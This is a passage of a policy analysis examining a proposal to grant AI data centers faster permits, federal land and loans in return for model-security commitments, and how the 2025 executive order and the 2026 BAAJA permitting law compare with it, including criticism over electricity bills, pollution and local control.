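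Datta expects courts to accept the broad reading. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Datta said that judges have tended to uphold such clauses, particularly in national security. Datta also pointed to Justice Gorsuch's opinion in Gundy, a Supreme Court case about how much power Congress may give the executive. The argument is that Congress can delegate more power over defense because the president already has authority there. But Gorsuch was writing in dissent, and the argument may show only that Congress could let the president ignore NEPA when making loans. Opponents would contest whether Congress did so in this clause.

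The other exemptions also have weaknesses. The report mentions that the Defense Department used the emergency procedures during the Gulf War in 1990, but a construction program lasting five years or more is hard to describe as an emergency. The emergency rule that Datta and Fist cite was also part of regulations that the Trump administration soon moved to abolish, although Datta noted in ChinaTalk that each agency still had its own NEPA rules. They cite Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii, a 1981 Supreme Court case, as a sign that courts limit the remedies for NEPA violations when national security is involved. However, that case concerned a Navy site where the presence of nuclear weapons was secret, whereas AI companies announce their data centers publicly.

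Datta told ChinaTalk that the aim was not "getting out of environmental rules". The plan would streamline procedure, mostly to make lawsuits less likely, and agencies might still do a review before leasing federal land. That is a fair description of a categorical exclusion, since a project that gets one must still comply with laws such as the Clean Water Act, but it fits the rest of the report less well. The report acknowledges that the Endangered Species Act exemption would let a project go ahead whatever it did to protected species. State environmental rules can limit what a plant emits, so overriding them would change more than procedure. The report also proposes keeping reviews secret, which would make it harder for opponents to sue because they couldn't see what the agency had studied. In his shorter version, Fist calls for waiving NEPA at high-priority facilities, without the hedging.

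Della Rocca warned in the same interview that an aggressive legal theory invites the lawsuits and injunctions that everyone wants to avoid. This is a serious problem for a plan meant to give investors certainty. A bank would probably prefer an ordinary review with a known end date to a waiver that a judge might strike down halfway through construction.

### Who pays when a project goes wrong

Datta and Fist write that the "cost of uncertainty" holds back new power plants. A power project needs money from three groups: equity investors, who own a share and take the most risk because they get paid last; lenders, who provide most of the funds but want predictable income; and buyers, who sign a power purchase agreement (PPA) that promises revenue once the plant is running. Each finds it easier to commit when the others already have. With a new technology, nobody knows how much the project will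 cost or how long the permits will take, and none of the three wants to be responsible for the overrun.

Developers usually deal with this by growing in steps. The geothermal company Fervo first built a 3.5-megawatt pilot, then raised more money for larger plants. Small steps limit how much anyone can lose, but they take years, and Datta wants to shorten each one.

The report's main example is NuScale, the first company to get American approval for a small reactor design. A group of utilities in Utah had agreed to buy 26% of its first plant's output at $59. Costs rose, and NuScale then asked for a deal for 80% at $89. The utilities refused and the project collapsed. The report gives these prices per kilowatt-hour, which must be a mistake, because $59 would be more than 600 times the 9 cents the report uses for industrial power. The prices make sense per megawatt-hour, since $89 per megawatt-hour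 is 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The corrected figures weaken the example a little. An AI company could easily have paid the higher price. On the report's numbers for Nvidia's H100 chip, the extra $30 per megawatt-hour would add about $184 a year to a hardware cost of $11,250. The Utah utilities had to answer to their customers, so part of NuScale's problem may have been its buyer. The report also attributes the price increase to interest rates and the price of materials. In the podcast, Datta distinguished true uncertainty from macroeconomic risks, which investors can model and assign probabilities to. Interest rates surely belong among those risks. Faster permits would still have helped, since a shorter wait leaves less time for rates and prices to move. Even a generous PPA pays nothing until the plant produces electricity, so someone other than the buyer must cover cost overruns before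 then.

This is why Datta and Fist prefer Amazon's approach. Microsoft, Google and Meta had mostly signed PPAs, including one for fusion power by 2028. Amazon invested $500 million directly in X-energy, a small-reactor developer, and paid for a feasibility study of a 320-megawatt plant with the utility group at Hanford. The report describes these as the only upfront investments by a large computing company in a new energy technology. The $500 million is about what it cost to install 11,000 H100s, less than half the number of chips that reportedly trained GPT-4. Datta seems undecided about how much more the companies can do. The report says they have plenty of cash, but in the May 2025 talk Datta said paying for power plants upfront would "blow their costs up".

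Federal loans could fill part of the gap, but the Loan Programs Office can't pay out until the NEPA review is finished, which for a reactor means waiting for the nuclear regulator's license. By then the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on design, site tests and parts that take years to make. The loan is supposed to cover some of these costs, but if the license never comes, the developer bears them all.

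Datta and Fist propose a categorical exclusion for work that has little or no physical effect, such as design and early purchasing. The office could then release the loan in stages as the project reached agreed milestones. The Interior Department already has an exclusion for routine financial transactions, and the Agriculture Department's rural utilities agency has one that covers some loans for purchases and cost overruns. Datta told Frazier and colleagues that it was perverse for an agency to face more paperwork when it lends to a company than when it does the work itself.

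This is one of the plan's best ideas, and it needs no wartime powers. But it moves risk to taxpayers, who would lose money on reactors that never get a license. A court might also question whether an agency that has already lent a large sum can still review the project honestly, so the early payments should probably stay small relative to the whole loan.

Another program in the same office, under Section 1706 of a 2005 energy law, could help fund the reuse of old coal sites. It can guarantee up to $250 billion in loans to replace or refit energy infrastructure, but projects that burn fossil fuels must reduce or capture emissions. Datta said in the May 2025 talk that the loans could pay to convert a coal plant to natural gas, which emits less carbon, and use the power lines already there. The converted plant would still have to wait for a turbine.

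### What the companies would owe

In exchange, the companies building, running and using the data centers would have to protect their networks, hardware, supply chains and staff. The report starts with existing standards, including the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors and a "zero trust" model, under which each user can reach only the data needed for the current task. Federal money has carried such conditions before. Grants for electrical grids in 2009 required cybersecurity plans, and the government can take back semiconductor subsidies from companies that break the security terms.

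Datta and Fist admit that these standards weren't written for AI data centers and wouldn't stop the best attackers, so they want the government to help directly. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats, track chip shipments and inspect equipment for tampering. A "red team" drawn from agencies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI would try to break into the sites using the most sophisticated methods known. The government would also screen staff and pay for research on securing AI chips. Fist expected powerful models to leak eventually, but thought delaying the leaks was worthwhile because companies would use their newest models internally first, including for cyber defense.

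The plan is vaguer about enforcement. The October report had named RAND's security level 4 as a goal, but the February plan doesn't set a minimum standard or any consequences for a company that falls short after it has its permits and power. A developer can also avoid the security terms and still build quickly if it can lease private land and bring in its own generators, as some have. Fist and Datta's plan therefore depends on power being scarce enough that the largest AI companies accept the deal.

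Staff screening drew the sharpest objection in ChinaTalk. Schneider said American AI depends on Chinese nationals, and that FBI checks on every new AI PhD would leave the country without an AI industry. Schneider thought there was some middle ground but moved on to another question, and neither Datta nor Fist replied. The report limits screening to people with access to sensitive hardware or information. That could mean a few hundred technicians or nearly every researcher at a lab, depending on whether it includes everyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

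## Government action and criticism, 2025 to 2026

Datta and Fist had proposed that AI companies get power and permits faster in return for securing their models. Within five months the Trump administration had adopted much of what they proposed on power and permits, but almost none of what they proposed on security. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order on data center permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), and the White House released its AI Action Plan alongside it. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order directs federal agencies to act, while the plan only recommends steps for them to consider.

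### What the order adopted

The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, grid equipment and chips they depend on. A special compute zone was supposed to host clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, fifty times that threshold. The order helps large projects anywhere, so it gives up the advantages of concentrating on a few regions.

| Proposal of February 2025 | What the government did |
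|---|---|
| A "czar" to coordinate the agencies | The order creates no such post and divides the work among four departments and several other offices |
| Zones on federal land | The order opens federal land to data centers, but without zones |
| DPA priority for turbines and grid equipment | Absent from the order |
| New categorical exclusions | Agencies had 10 days to list existing ones that could help, and must work on new ones |
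| Earlier payment of federal loans | The order presumes that aid below half of a project's cost needs no NEPA review |
| Ordinary gas plants allowed | Yes, and coal too |
| Security commitments from companies | None |

A summary of the Action Plan on Mondaq, a legal news site, calls David Sacks, who led the work on the plan, the "White House AI and Crypto Czar". That job is much broader than getting agencies to agree on permits and power for a few sites.

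Trump's order sets no number of sites on federal land and no date for choosing them, whereas Biden's order set both. Still, the Energy Department named four of its own sites a day after Trump signed the order: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a nuclear history, like the Hanford site that Datta and Fist used as a model. A developer must still find money, equipment and power for each site.

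On loans, the order goes further than Datta and Fist, who wanted a categorical exclusion only for design work and early purchases. Under the order, agencies presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost isn't a "major Federal action" and so isn't subject to NEPA. The presumption rests on a NEPA clause about money that an agency doesn't closely control after paying it out. Datta and Fist's plan to release loans in stages fits that clause poorly, because an agency that checks milestones before each payment has considerable control. A reactor would still need a license from the nuclear regulator, with its own review. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* adds that many parts of the order require changes to existing regulations, which take a long time and will probably bring lawsuits.

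Leaving out the DPA may have mattered less than it seems. Priority orders would only have moved AI companies up the queue for turbines. The executive order makes factories for such equipment eligible for the same financial support as the data centers, and a new factory would shorten the queue, though not for some years.

The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power equipment as eligible, along with equipment for other sources that can run on demand. It doesn't mention solar or wind. Datta and Fist had become more favorable to solar with batteries by February 2025, so the order is narrower than their plan on this point.

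### The missing security terms

The order's opening section links data centers to national security, but the rest requires little of companies. A project can qualify for help because it protects national security, agencies must consider national security when they look for money to offer, and leases on military bases are subject to the Defense Department's security needs. None of these provisions requires a company to protect its models to get a permit, a loan or a site.

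The Action Plan also recommends guardrails against adversaries tampering with the infrastructure and new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to the Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025). The law firm Jones Day (2025) describes these centers as facilities for the military and intelligence agencies. The standards could later serve as the minimum that Datta and Fist's plan lacked, but commercial developers don't currently have to meet them to receive government help.

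Datta and Fist ended up further from their security goal than when they started. They had criticized the security terms in Biden's order as weak, and Trump's order revoked those terms without replacing them. The government also lost some bargaining power, because a company that can already get faster permits and cheap loans has little reason to accept an expensive security program in exchange for them.

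Protecting a model against theft doesn't make it safe to use. Faster construction also brings stronger models sooner, which is a further concern for anyone who thinks AI safety research needs more time.

### Courts, tax credits and a new permitting law

Some of what Datta wanted came from the Supreme Court, which decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had thrown out the railway's approval because the agency hadn't properly studied the extra drilling and refining that the line might cause elsewhere. All eight justices who took part disagreed with that decision. The Court told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should reach, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. It added that a flaw in a review doesn't always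 justify cancelling the approval. If agencies write overlong reviews because they fear judges, as Datta argues, the ruling should let them write shorter ones.

Datta argued in May 2025 for keeping the clean-energy tax credits from the Inflation Reduction Act. The budget law that Trump signed that July ended them early for wind and solar projects, which had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their credits into the 2030s, with new limits on Chinese parts and ownership. Geothermal power, Datta's longest-standing interest, was therefore affected less than projects combining solar and batteries, which lost the credit for the solar part.

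Congress then changed the rules for lawsuits over environmental reviews. A bipartisan group of senators released the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 in November, the House passed it 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Opponents now have 150 days to challenge a review. Only those who commented during the public comment period can sue, and a court that finds a flaw can only send the review back to the agency for correction.

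All three rules resemble proposals in IFP's papers. The 2022 paper proposed restricting lawsuits to people who had filed detailed comments. One version of the 2023 bargain would have ruled out injunctions six months after an agency's decision. IFP's February 2026 paper would have made sending the review back the normal remedy, and the Act makes it the only one. The Act also gives the federal government backstop authority to choose routes for power lines and approve them, as IFP's co-founder Alec Stapp (2026) explains in *It’s now or never for permitting reform in Congress*. That goes beyond the 2023 bargain, which left those choices to states and utilities. Another part of the Act eases the rules for geothermal projects.

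Under the new rules, the court that faulted the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line's environmental study in January 2022 could have ordered a better study but couldn't have blocked construction because of it. The groups' separate objection under the refuge law might still have stopped the work. The drawback of the new rules is that an agency may now correct its study of a project after construction is finished.

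CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reported that House Democratic leaders said the bill "eliminates judicial review". That is an exaggeration, but the right to a corrected study is much less useful once a pipeline has been built. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the bill and 165 voted against it.

Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and the results will test Datta's theory about litigation better than the old data could. If fear of lawsuits caused much of the delay, reviews should get noticeably shorter after that, but they probably won't if understaffing was the bigger problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must also fund more capacity at the agencies if it wants them to do permitting well.

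The Act matters less for data centers than for the power lines and pipelines that supply them, because a company that builds on private land and needs no federal permit never had to go through NEPA review.

### Evidence of influence

There is little evidence that Datta and Fist shaped the July 2025 order, although it resembles their plan. The order has none of the plan's most distinctive parts, which were DPA priority, a single coordinator and security in return for speed. The ideas it shares with their plan were common by then. Biden's order had already offered federal land and called for new categorical exclusions.

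AI companies made similar requests. OpenAI proposed "AI economic zones" with faster permits in January 2025. In March, Anthropic urged the White House to aim for 50 GW of additional power for AI by 2027. The Mondaq summary credits tech leaders, who had more access to the administration than most think tanks, with the push for faster permits.

The British government also announced special zones, called AI Growth Zones, in January 2025, a month before Datta and Fist published their plan. As in that plan, the government picks places where building should be easier. It promises data centers there faster planning decisions and better access to power. The main benefit is again speed rather than protection for models. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the national fusion laboratory.

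The evidence that IFP influenced BAAJA is stronger. Noah Smith, who published Stapp's article on the blog Noahpinion, wrote that IFP had been "at the forefront of promoting and explaining" the bill. Employ America, Datta's other employer, published an estimate that the bill would create up to 105,600 industrial jobs, and Stapp cited that estimate. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's main Democratic sponsors, wrote of "over 100,000" jobs in *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). He may well have taken the number from Employ America, but the similarity between the figures doesn't prove it.

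This shows that the two groups helped promote the bill, but not that they wrote it. Congress had tried and failed to pass large permitting bills in 2022 and 2024, so the senators had earlier drafts to work from. It is also unclear how much of the groups' work on BAAJA was Datta's, since Stapp and their colleague Aidan Mackenzie signed IFP's main pieces on it.

### Household bills

By late 2026 data centers had become very unpopular. In Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), Robinson Meyer and Jael Holzman report that 71% of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Within hours of BAAJA's release, its opponents planned to tie it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript of a call among environmental groups. Some supporters answered that the bill wouldn't help data centers at all. Meyer and Holzman reject that claim, but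 they also deny that the bill is an unqualified gift to the industry.

Much of the anger is about electricity prices. PJM, the largest American grid operator, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and its customers bear the cost. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that cost for 2025–26 to data centers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replies that data centers aren't among the three largest causes of growing electricity demand worldwide, and that high consumption is a problem only if it causes concrete harm. The second point is reasonable, but the global ranking is of little use to a household in New Jersey, whose bill depends on the local grid.

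The Institute for Progress (IFP) has accepted the main complaint. In its explainer *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), Mackenzie writes that data centers can raise other customers' costs and should pay for every cost they create. When Datta and Fist compared power sources in 2024, they treated higher prices for other customers as a drawback of buying power from existing reactors, whereas Mackenzie applies the concern to data centers in general. Datta didn't sign the explainer, so it isn't direct evidence that Datta's view has changed. But it fits the cost comparison in the February 2025 report, since a company that spends so much more on chips than on electricity can also afford to pay for new power lines.

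According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, leading AI companies have promised to add enough new generation for their data centers and to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Marianne Lavelle (2026) wrote in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* that BAAJA would force them by law to pay their grid costs, which is more dependable than a pledge.

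Sites with their own power plants, which Datta and Fist favored, raise a similar question if they use the grid for backup. In December 2025, FERC directed the largest grid operator to set clear rules for data centers beside power plants, according to the National Law Review.

### Pollution and local control

Environmental groups worry about what the extra power plants will burn. Earthjustice's *This bill will fast-track the dirty data center buildout* (2026) argues that BAAJA sacrifices clean water, tribal rights, public lands and endangered species to pipelines, mines, power plants and data centers. It criticizes the Act, not Datta or IFP. But Earthjustice's Abbie Dillen praised the Act's transmission provisions, telling Heatmap News that no chamber of Congress had ever passed a transmission package so well designed to unleash clean energy.

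The two sides disagree about which kind of energy gains more from easier permits. Stapp points out that opponents challenged in court 64% of the solar projects that needed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and that 32% were canceled. Both rates were higher than for fossil fuel projects. This supports the argument in IFP's 2022 paper that NEPA now protects the fossil fuel industry.

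In *Potential impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), Kevin Kircher of Purdue University modeled the American energy system of 2025 with and without the Act in full effect. With at least 75% probability, the Act increased clean energy, increased fossil energy by more, and raised greenhouse gas emissions and deaths from air pollution. Each extra kilowatt-hour of clean electricity came with 1.7 kilograms of extra emissions, compared with the roughly 1 kilogram a coal plant emits per kilowatt-hour it generates.

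These findings conflict less than they seem to. Solar projects can be more likely to face a lawsuit while the fossil fuel industry still gains more in total from faster approvals, because it is much larger. Kircher's results also depend on assumptions about how strongly each industry would respond, and Stapp cites other modeling, by the Rhodium Group, to argue that the Act is good for emissions. For AI, Kircher's worry seems justified in the short run, since Datta and Fist themselves looked mainly to gas for power in the 2020s.

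Local opposition had become a serious obstacle even before opinion turned so sharply. By early 2025, Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, had counted $18 billion of projects blocked by opponents and another $46 billion delayed. Faster NEPA review does not resolve a company's dispute with a county zoning board. Datta and Fist had anticipated this problem to some extent, as they recommended federal land partly because local authorities have little control there.

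Moving data centers to federal land to get around local objections now faces political opposition. Oregon's senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, held up BAAJA in November 2026 to try to keep data centers off public lands, according to Kate Groetzinger's *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (2026), from the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on data centers, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Using federal land to avoid local objections could easily strengthen support for bills like that.

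### Public money for rich companies

The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) calculates that the federal government let three companies avoid $50 billion in taxes in 2025 alone, which left them more cash for building. Datta's proposals rely on loans that borrowers are supposed to repay, so the figure has little bearing on them. The AI Now Institute, which studies the tech industry's power, raises a more relevant concern when it urges the government to rule out a bailout for AI companies. Its discussion includes the reopening of Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft with electricity, a project that received a $1 billion loan from the Energy Department in November 2025.

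The Three Mile Island loan is hard to defend by Datta and Fist's reasoning, because they wanted federal money to go to new technologies that private lenders avoid. Three Mile Island is an existing reactor with an established owner and a 20-year contract with one of the richest companies in the world. A small geothermal or reactor company has a much better case for public help. The February plan also defended subsidies to the rich on the grounds that the public would get better-protected AI models in return. The July 2025 order offers loans, grants and tax incentives without requiring such protection.
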